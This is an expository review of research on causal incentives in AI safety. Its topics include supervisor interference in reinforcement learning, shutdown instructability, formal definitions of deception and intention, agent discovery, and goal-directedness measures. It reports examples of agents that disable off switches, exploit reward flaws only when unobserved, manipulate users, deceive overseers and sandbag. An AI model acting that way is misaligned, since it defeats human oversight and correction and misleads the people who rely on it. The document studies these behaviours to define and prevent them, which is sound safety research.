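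Fox and colleagues also proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies is PPAD-hard, so no fast general method is known. The table gives their results for three questions about behavioural policies. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree.

| Question | In general | In easier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent exceed a given score against fixed opponents? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete if treewidth is bounded |
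| Is a given set of policies a Nash equilibrium? | coNP^PP-complete | coNP-complete if treewidth is bounded |
| Does any Nash equilibrium exist? | NEXPTIME-hard | Always yes if no agent's own rules depend on one another in a circle |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP problem. In the class NP^PP, even checking a proposed policy involves a hard probability calculation. NEXPTIME-hard problems are harder than anything in NP. Bounding the treewidth makes the probabilities easy to calculate, but finding a good policy remains hard unless the agent also has few decisions and few observations. Fox and colleagues conclude that MAIDs suit problems with a limited number of decisions and low treewidth. This seriously limits their use for calculating equilibria in large systems of interacting agents.

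### Agents who disagree about the game

All the models so far assume that the players know which game they are playing. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) dropped this assumption in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. In their example, a person tests whether an AI system reports its capability honestly. The system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability otherwise, and the person can see which. The system gets 1 if the person deploys it and −1 if not. The person gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying the system.

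The system misunderstands the test. It thinks that the person cannot see its capability and that the person wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system, so it has reason to always report low capability. When its capability is high, the person sees the lie and refuses to deploy it. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either the real game or the one the system imagines.

Foxabbott and colleagues represent the situation with two "subjective" MAIDs, one real and one imagined. Each consists of a diagram and a statement of which subjective MAID each player believes in. In the real MAID, the person believes in the real MAID and the system believes in the imagined one. In the imagined MAID, both believe in the imagined one. Together, the two MAIDs specify what each player thinks the other thinks, to any depth. Most earlier work assumed that players start with shared beliefs and then receive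 different information. Here, any shared starting belief would have to give the real situation a probability of zero.

A Nash equilibrium still exists in this kind of model if the game is finite and the players have perfect recall, but it can be a poor prediction. Suppose the system always reports low capability. In the imagined game, deploying it would be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the person, so a rational person would always deploy it. Yet an equilibrium allows the person's policy for the imagined game to be random, because the person knows that game isn't real and loses nothing by planning badly for it. The system believes the game is real, so it has no reason to expect random behaviour.

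Foxabbott and colleagues propose an alternative for players who reason to a limited depth. At the lowest level, a player treats everyone else's policy as fixed, so the game reduces to an ordinary single-agent problem. The solution becomes an input to the next level, and so on up to the real game. For instance, if the system assumes that people deploy any system that reports low capability, its best response is to report low capability. A person who foresees this will deploy the system only when the report is true. The prediction depends on the assumption at the lowest level, which the modeller has to supply.

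## Formal definitions of shutdown, deception, intention and harm, 2021 to 2024

Between 2021 and 2024, members of the working group and their collaborators proposed causal definitions of deception, intention, harm and human control. A causal game contains only decisions, outcomes and payoffs, so these concepts have to be defined in those terms. For example, a system that hides its capability so that a person will deploy it seems to be lying, but calling this a lie within a causal game requires a definition of lying. The researchers began with a narrower question about control, asking what an agent learns if a person keeps overriding it.

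### Learning under a supervisor who intervenes

A supervisor might stop a robot just before it drives off a ledge, so that what the robot does differs from what its policy chose. To cover such cases, Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, added one ingredient to the standard model of reinforcement learning. It is a function

P(a | π, s),

the probability that action a actually happens in state s if the agent's policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it covers a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act, as well as an off switch or a damaged motor. Langlois and Everitt call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

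The learning algorithm determines whether the agent learns to get around the supervisor. Q-learning and SARSA both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, but they make different assumptions about the next step.

- **Q-learning** assumes that the agent will take the best available action next. The chance of interference appears nowhere in its equations, so it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered.
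- **Virtual SARSA** assumes that the agent will take whatever action its policy chooses next. It ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.
- **Empirical SARSA** uses the action that actually happens next. It therefore allows for interference at later steps, but not for interference with its present action.
- **Evolution strategies** do not estimate Q at all. They try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most, so they aim for the best policy given the interference.

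Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual SARSA converge in this way if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Empirical SARSA converges only if its equations have a solution, and Langlois and Everitt found a case with no solution. The proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for each state and action, so they do not extend automatically to neural networks. Jan Leike and colleagues had thought that whether an algorithm ignores interference depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following. The proofs rule out this explanation because virtual SARSA learns about the policy it is following and still ignores interference.

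In the main experiment, an agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, but ends up in the other one 10% of the time. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. If the agent reaches reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent loses 3. The average rewards in the table follow from these rules.

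| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. An honest agent would average 1.8. Evolution strategies averaged more by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. Langlois and Everitt argue that the designer may be better off with Q-learning despite its poor score, because Q-learning makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

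Ignoring interference can also be a disadvantage. In one small grid world, the agent passes a button that disables its off switch. In another, it passes a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes its later movements erratic. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual SARSA left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical SARSA or evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. A designer can sometimes get an agent to avoid the whisky and leave the off switch alone by recording the action the agent chose while drunk and treating the stumble as part of the environment. This works only if the modification depends only on the policy's choice in the current state.

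### Harm and what would have happened otherwise

Supervisors intervene to prevent harm, but they cannot always tell from outcome statistics who has caused it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, but doctors prefer the first, which kills nobody.

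To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues adapted a standard view in philosophy, that an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Let ā be a default action, which in this case is no treatment. The harm done by action a is

E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a)) | what actually happened],

where U is the patient's utility. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Richens and colleagues proved that the expected benefit of an action minus its expected harm always equals its gain in expected utility over the default. If survival is worth 1, the safer treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and a harm of 0. The treatment that sometimes kills has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% who die would have recovered by themselves. Both gain 0.3, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Subtracting λ times the harm from the utility,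 with λ above 0, makes the agent prefer the safer treatment.

Penalising deaths after the dangerous treatment more heavily would fail in a population where the two treatments swap their effects, because the penalty would steer the agent towards the treatment that kills people. Richens and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, there is some change in how outcomes arise that makes the objective favour a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another has at least as high an expected utility and does less harm. Retraining the agent after the change does not help. The theorem requires a default action and at least two others, and the outcome must matter enough that no action is guaranteed to be better than another. The harm-averse objective never has this problem. The theorem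 shows only that a damaging change exists, not that a deployed system is likely to meet it.

Aversion to risk is a poor substitute for aversion to harm. In one example, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she earns. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which could turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, however risk-averse it is. Beyond a certain level of risk aversion, it cancels the investment, because it treats the market's fluctuations as though it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant, by contrast, never lowers Alice's expected return.

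Harm is difficult to measure, however, because it depends on counterfactuals. Even a perfect trial of the two treatments would find only that survival is 50% without treatment and 80% with either one. Those figures are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2 for either treatment. Richens and colleagues assume that the causal model is known. Without that assumption, they can only put an upper limit on the harm.

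They tried the method on a model of the drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Harm here means that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. A lower dose could reduce the expected harm by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%, though the size of the reduction in harm depends on the model's assumptions about how individual patients vary.

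The philosophical view has well-known counterexamples. If one gunman kills a man whom a second gunman would otherwise have shot, the victim is no worse off than he would have been, so the first gunman seems to have done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that philosophers of causation face the same puzzles, and for such cases they use a version of their measure that follows particular causal paths. Omissions are another difficulty. Keeping golf clubs that you might have given to a friend harms the friend if the default action is to give them, but not if it is to keep them, and the default cannot be derived mathematically. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a rival definition that compares the outcome with a default level of utility. Richens and colleagues object that it classifies harmless actions as harmful and can be computed only in small models.

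### Conditions for a safe shutdown

A harm-averse agent can still be wrong about what people want, so people need to be able to switch it off. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) identifies the conditions under which an off switch protects its user. In its example, a user is equally likely to value or dislike a chatbot. The user gets 1 from a conversation they value, −1 from one they dislike and 0 if the chatbot shuts down. The chatbot can manipulate users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and it decides whether to obey.

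A chatbot that leaves users alone and obeys them gives them an average utility of 1/2, and so does one that manipulates every user and then does the opposite of what they ask. Both stop exactly when they should, but only the obedient one leaves users in control.

In general, a shutdown problem contains the path

first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility.

The system may influence the shutdown request through its first decision and ignore it at its second. Shutdown is a separate node because a system that tries to obey may fail, for example if it has created other agents that keep running. Carey's thesis calls these problems shutdown games. A system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

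- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the system and any agents it has created certainly stop. Formally, P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The do() matters because it covers requests that the human would never make in practice.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would be better off if the system stopped. Requesting it more often than that is allowed.
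- **Caution:** shutting down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0. Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt proved that the human's expected utility is then at least 0. Whenever the human would be better off without the system, a vigilant human asks it to stop and an obedient system does so. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good for the human as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down gives the human an expected utility of at least 0.

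The manipulative chatbot meets a weaker standard, "shutdown alignment", because it shuts down whenever it needs to. But if its users' values changed so that they cared only about whether it obeyed them, they would be better off if it had shut down, because it always disobeys and they would get −1. Alex Turner had proposed that people really want "non-obstruction" from a controllable system, which means that it would not leave them worse off than shutdown even if they wanted something else. Michael Dennis conjectured that only a system open to correction could offer this, and Carey and Everitt largely confirmed the conjecture. They showed that a system is non-obstructive, for every change in values and behaviour that leaves the human vigilant, exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

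Carey and Everitt compared their conditions with corrigibility, which Nate Soares and colleagues had described informally in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or assists correction, does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs its safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down even if it builds other agents. Shutdown instructability covers most of this, but it permits some manipulation. For example, a system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as those people were better off overall. Corrigibility also concerns what a system tries to do, while Carey and Everitt's conditions concern only its actions and their consequences.

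Three earlier proposals for training controllable systems fall short of the conditions unless one makes strong assumptions.

| Proposal | What the agent maximises | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Its task reward, plus compensation that makes a shutdown request neither good nor bad for it | It plans as if no request will come, so it may create agents that will not stop |
| Causal indifference | Its performance if asked to continue plus its performance if asked to stop, ignoring its own influence on the request | It prepares to stop, but has no reason to keep the human informed |
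| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) | The human's utility, which it has to infer | It may disregard the human if its starting beliefs are wrong |

In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, manipulating the human also helps the agent with its task. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate, and the human sometimes fails to request a needed shutdown. With utility indifference, the human's expected utility is −1/4. In another example, a CIRL agent distorts the human's report of their preferences and corrects for the distortion it expects. If the agent is wrong about how the human reacts to manipulation, the human's utility is −2/3, compared with 2/3 if the agent had left them alone and followed the report.

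Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the task reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, and finds a policy that meets these conditions if one exists. But vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, and a designer who knew that utility could train the system to maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this, and present the conditions as a target for methods that need less knowledge, such as training systems to explain the consequences of their plans. Even obedience requires a definition of shutdown, which is not obvious for a system that runs an electricity network. The graph is also less useful here than elsewhere in the programme. As Carey notes in his thesis, safety depends on exactly how the system responds to a shutdown request, and an arrow in the graph shows only that it might respond.

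### Deception as an intentionally caused false belief

Vigilance fails if a system deceives the person watching it, but deception is also a problem when nobody is trying to shut the system down. Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Everitt defined deception for causal games in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, presented at NeurIPS in 2023. They also gave graphical criteria. According to the Causal Incentives website, they illustrated these with experiments on reinforcement learning agents and language models.

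The definition follows a standard one in philosophy, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one does not hold oneself. To apply it to machines, Ward and his co-authors had to define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently after observing that it is false. A signaller then deceives a target about a proposition if

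1. the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the signaller does not believe the proposition.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies this to a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and either defends its position or retreats. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

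In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but only 1 by retreating and being attacked. When the signaller defends, the target does not attack. The target would act the same way if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but would attack if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it believes that the signaller is strong. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3. A weak signaller therefore defends in order to prevent an attack, so it brings about this effect intentionally. Because the signaller knows that it is weak, it is deceiving the target.

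The behavioural account of belief has some odd consequences. Someone who takes an umbrella because there is a 30% chance of rain acts just as they would if they knew it would rain, and would leave the umbrella at home if they knew it would stay dry. They therefore believe it will rain under this definition, even though they think it probably won't. The definition also misses lies that make no practical difference. Someone who would act the same way whether or not they knew the truth has no belief on the matter under this definition, so nobody can deceive them about it.

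Other researchers have defined deception without referring to intention. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), takes its definition from the study of animal signalling and emphasises that the deceiver benefits. These definitions are easier to apply to a system whose reasons are unknown. The causal definition makes a finer distinction, because it excludes false beliefs that a system causes as a side effect.

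Sahbane and colleagues also compared two ways of training a signaller not to deceive. The first, a path-specific objective, removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's during training. The second, a "shield", starts from a policy known to be safe and accepts a better one only after checking every possible situation for deception. Both produced the best honest policy in the war game. In another game, the signaller could earn reward only by telling the target which of three numbers to bet on, and 10% of the time it gained more from a wrong bet. The path-specific agent learned nothing, because the objective had removed its only route to reward. The shielded agent learned to report the number truthfully. Both games last a single step and the target's policy never changes, so the results are a proof of concept. Checking every situation would quickly become impractical in larger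 problems.

### Intention and the reasons for an action

The definition of deception depends on a definition of intention, which *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) developed in more detail. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

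In general, an agent with policy π intends to cause an outcome O if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with O as it would have been under π].

In other words, once the outcome is guaranteed, the alternative is at least as good. The definition allows a set of outcomes to meet this condition jointly, because people may give to charity to help others, look good and reduce their tax bill when none of these reasons would be enough alone. The set must be as small as possible, which excludes incidental outcomes such as receiving the charity's newsletter. The guarantee can also apply only in some circumstances. For example, a spy who sends submarines towards a minefield does not intend the result when the signal fails and a submarine goes there by chance.

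Ward and colleagues evaluate intention in the agent's own model of the world. In their example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill the pedestrian. They prove that if an agent intends an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's model. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner lacked this property. It implied that a video recommender intends its users to fall asleep with the app running, even if it has no influence on whether they do, because that is the best outcome for the recommender.

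The graphical test for intention is the same as for an instrumental control incentive. It checks for a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility, and it is again sound and complete. Means to an end therefore count as intended. A robot that must buy beans and avoid being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends all of these things.

Lawyers may find the definition too narrow. Under it, as with Alice's car, someone who blows up an aeroplane to collect the insurance on it does not intend to kill the passengers. Hal Ashton, who drew up a list of requirements for a legal definition of intention suited to algorithms, wanted near-certain side effects to count as indirectly intended. Ward and colleagues chose to capture only direct intention.

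The definition can also overlook manipulation. In the recommender example, the provocative post is the better choice only because it makes a moderate user's opinion strong, which gives it a 0.7 chance of a click. Suppose the opinion were guaranteed to become strong whatever the recommender showed. The calm post would still have only a 0.5 chance, so the recommender would still choose the provocative one. Under the definition, it therefore did not intend to change the opinion.

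Carey's thesis offers a second notion that handles this case. Ward and colleagues, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, use what Carey calls additive intent: they ask whether an alternative policy would become as good as the chosen one if it also produced the outcome. Under "subtractive" intent, an agent intends an outcome if the chosen policy would be no better than the alternative without it. With the opinion held at moderate, the provocative post's chance of a click falls to 0.4, below the calm post's 0.5, so the recommender does intend the change in this sense. Both notions have the same graphical test. I think the subtractive version is better for detecting manipulation.

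### Testing language models for intentions

Nobody can yet reliably read an AI system's causal model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also gave a behavioural version of their definition of intention. An observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. They proved that this test agrees with the definition based on the system's causal model if the system responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when that is worthwhile.

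They first applied the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so it did intend to get the coin.

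Ward and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, by editing the prompt to guarantee outcomes. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew an aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another case, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. When its instructions specified that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first.

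The result was harder to interpret in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have understood all along, and the new wording changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, because a sentence that guarantees an outcome also gives the model new information. This problem also applies to the heart attack example. These were also individual demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues did not measure how often GPT-4 behaved this way.

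Some researchers doubt that words such as "belief" and "intention" apply to language models. Murray Shanahan warned in 2022 against saying that such models believe, know or intend things. In 2023 Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues left intention out of their definition of lying by language models because they thought the concept was not clearly defined for these systems. Ward and colleagues answer that a behavioural test gives the words a precise meaning. They accept that the test covers a broad range of systems. Under it, a thermostat that turns off the heating once the room is certain to stay warm would count as intending to warm the room. They regard the test as more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. They argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough to qualify approximately, but concede that it is unclear how far their assumptions hold for language models.

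A language model can meet the definition of deception without having beliefs, because the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the proposition is true. The target must hold the false belief, and the target is often a person. If the target is another language model, an experimenter can test for a belief by putting the proposition or its negation in the prompt and seeing whether the model acts differently, though a change of wording alone can also alter its answer. An accuser has to establish that the system intentionally caused the target's decision, and the C-4 example is a reason for caution about such claims. The accuser also has to know that the proposition is false, which is a separate problem when it concerns facts that humans cannot check.

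## Deciding which systems are agents and how strongly they pursue goals, 2022 to 2026

Incentive analysis starts from a hand-drawn diagram, and an analyst who draws the wrong part of a system as the decision can miss an important incentive. Paul Christiano raised this objection privately in 2019, using a common reinforcement learning design called an actor-critic. The critic predicts the reward of each possible action, the actor takes the action with the highest prediction, and training rewards the critic for accuracy. If the analyst draws the critic as the sole agent, which seems reasonable because the actor only follows the critic's predictions, then neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility. The graphical criterion then implies that the system has no incentive to influence either, although it is designed to earn reward by changing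 the world.

### A test for agency

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues defined an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition does not require the analyst to know in advance where the agent is. A firm is an agent because it would set another price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

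Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether it includes the process that created it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat on the wall would behave as before. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together form an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning system is usually an agent while it trains, but not after its policy has been frozen. The distinction is less clear for language models, because a model with fixed weights can change its plan when the prompt describes a changed situation.

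Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into an experiment using a mechanised causal graph, which has the same extra rule nodes as causal games. In a causal game the modeller already knows who the players are, but here the modeller has to identify them from the arrows between the rule nodes.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It moves left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips to the wrong side a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

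0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

against 0.3 if it tries to go left. The variables are the mouse's move, its new position and whether it gets the cheese.

1. **Find the ordinary arrows.** The experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes one variable and sees which others respond. The move affects the position, and the position affects whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. **Change the rules.** If the cheese is now usually on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts going left. It also switches if the ice gets so bad that it usually slips. Arrows therefore run to the mouse's rule from the rule for the cheese and from the rule for the position.
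3. **Separate ends from means.** The experimenter makes the chance of cheese the same in every square. The mouse now has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so there is no similar link to cut.
4. **Check why the mouse adapts.** The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its move. It stops adapting to the location of the cheese, which shows that it had been adapting because its move made a difference.
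5. **Label the nodes.** The arrow from the cheese rule to the mouse's rule has passed both tests. The variable at its head, the move, is a decision, and the variable at its tail, getting the cheese, is a utility.

The procedure finds two agents with different utilities when applied to the actor-critic. The single-agent criteria do not cover that diagram, and Kenton and colleagues left the analysis of incentives in multi-agent diagrams to later work. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent does show the expected incentives to control the state and the reward.

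The method also exposed a gap in one of the programme's own proposals, which was to reward a recommender for predicted clicks so that it gains nothing by changing users' opinions. If the designers train the click predictor on data from past users, a change in how people react to posts would change the predictor, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender is then adapting to the way its posts influence people, which the original diagram does not show. Kenton and colleagues concluded that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no rule other than an agent's own depends on another rule. This condition is hard to meet because developers often learn a reward function from data about the people whom the system will affect.

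### What the experiment needs

Kenton and colleagues proved that their algorithms recover the correct diagram under several assumptions. The experimenter must be able to replace the rule for any variable with any deterministic function. Every agent must be able to learn of each replacement, respond optimally to it, and always break ties in the same way. Each agent's decisions and utilities must also form a connected group, separate from other agents' decisions and utilities. This last assumption excludes some important cases. The algorithms treat a human and a robot with a shared utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), as a single agent. They also fail to detect an agent that can affect its own utility only by changing another agent's rule.

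A reinforcement learning system usually has to be retrained to learn about a change in the rules. The experimenter would have to retrain it for many combinations of rules, each time watching enough episodes to work out what it had learned. That is feasible in a small simulation but would be extremely expensive for a large language model, and no experimenter can set the rule by which real people form their opinions. Kenton and colleagues worked through their own examples as thought experiments, which can still reveal mistakes in a diagram.

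The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes, although the analyst no longer has to guess which one is the decision. If the graph omits the true utility, the procedure labels that utility's parents as utilities instead.

### Decision theories in the same graphs

Mechanised graphs separate a decision from the rule that produces it, which helps in comparing theories of rational choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates this with Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. In the graph, the prediction depends on your decision rule.

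- **Evidential decision theory** maximises E[U | D = d, observations]. Taking one box is evidence that it is full, so this is worth $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both.
- **Causal decision theory** maximises E[U | do(D = d), observations]. The intervention cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision carries no information about the prediction. Taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more.
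- **Functional decision theory** maximises E[U | do(decision rule = r)], without conditioning on observations. Changing the rule changes the prediction, so it is better to take one box.

Functional decision theory also treats all copies of an agent's program as changing together. MacDermott and colleagues point out that no one yet knows how to discover such "logical" effects by experiment. Earlier incentive analysis assumed that agents use causal decision theory, and agents that reason differently may have different incentives.

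### A score for goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) defines a measure of how goal-directed a system is, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The measure builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

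Given a proposed utility U, they predict how agents of every level of competence would behave, making each prediction as random as that level allows. For one decision, the predictions have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where s is what the agent observes. The agent is choosing at random if β is 0, and its choices approach the optimum as β grows. The score shows how far the best of these predictions improves on a random guess among n options:

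MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D | S)] − log(1/n).

The expectation uses the system's actual behaviour. With several decisions, the terms add up.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, and the proposed utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 of going towards the cheese. Its average log probability is

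0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A random guess gets log ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would score the same, because β can be negative.

Multiplying the utility by a constant does not change the score, and an agent scores 0 for any utility it cannot affect. If the utility is unknown, an analyst can search a set of candidates for the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid where wind can blow the agent over a cliff. Scores fell towards 0 as they made the policy more random. When they enlarged the target area, the optimal policy scored lower for reaching it, because success was then weaker evidence of deliberate effort. The search over candidate utilities still gave a high score, because the agent always headed for the nearest part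 of the target.

The measure does not need a causal graph, but the analyst must be able to run other policies in the same environment. The choice of variables matters here too. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for producing exactly the actions it produces, so scoring a language model on its own text would be pointless. The score also covers only observed situations, so scores from the training levels alone could not have shown whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

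### Separating ability from willingness

An agent can score badly on MEG because it lacks skill and not because it lacks interest in the goal. In April 2025, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

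For example, suppose a model could build an 18 cm tower if it used all its abilities, and random choices would give 15 cm. If it builds 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A less capable model can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

It is difficult to estimate how well the model could have done, so Everitt and colleagues broke each task into subtasks and tested those separately. In one task, the model could measure blocks with an unreliable ruler as often as it liked, and then had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If the model's tower was shorter than the simulated builder's, they counted the shortfall as ability that the model had not used. In the other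 tasks, the model divided blocks into two towers of similar height, built such towers despite random disturbances, or did all of this together.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but lost that advantage when they also had to plan. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of full goal-directedness.

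Thomas Kwa wrote in a forum comment headed *GDM paper* that the measure was mostly saturated, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. He thought it could still help detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. But it can detect this only if the model tries harder on the subtasks than on the whole task. If the model holds back on both, it will look incapable and get a high score. The method also needs tasks that divide neatly into parts.

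These scores are for models now well over a year old, and the test excluded "thinking" models because they often made up the environment's replies. Tests from November 2026 suggest that agents still leave ability unused on much harder tasks. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), agents built on DeepSeek and MiMo models tried to exploit software vulnerabilities over long runs. Making them continue after they stopped could bring out more capability, depending on the difficulty of the task. Agents also tended to achieve less of something in runs where they judged it impossible.

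More effort does not always indicate a more capable or committed agent, although Everitt and colleagues had used the number of measurements as a second indicator of goal-directedness. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compared seven current models on software engineering tasks, and the model that took the fewest steps ranked second, while the one that took the most ranked fourth. Neither 2026 test calculates the 2025 score, so they cannot show whether newer models are more goal-directed by that definition.

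### Can anyone measure a goal?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself. They give several cases in which the measures work poorly.

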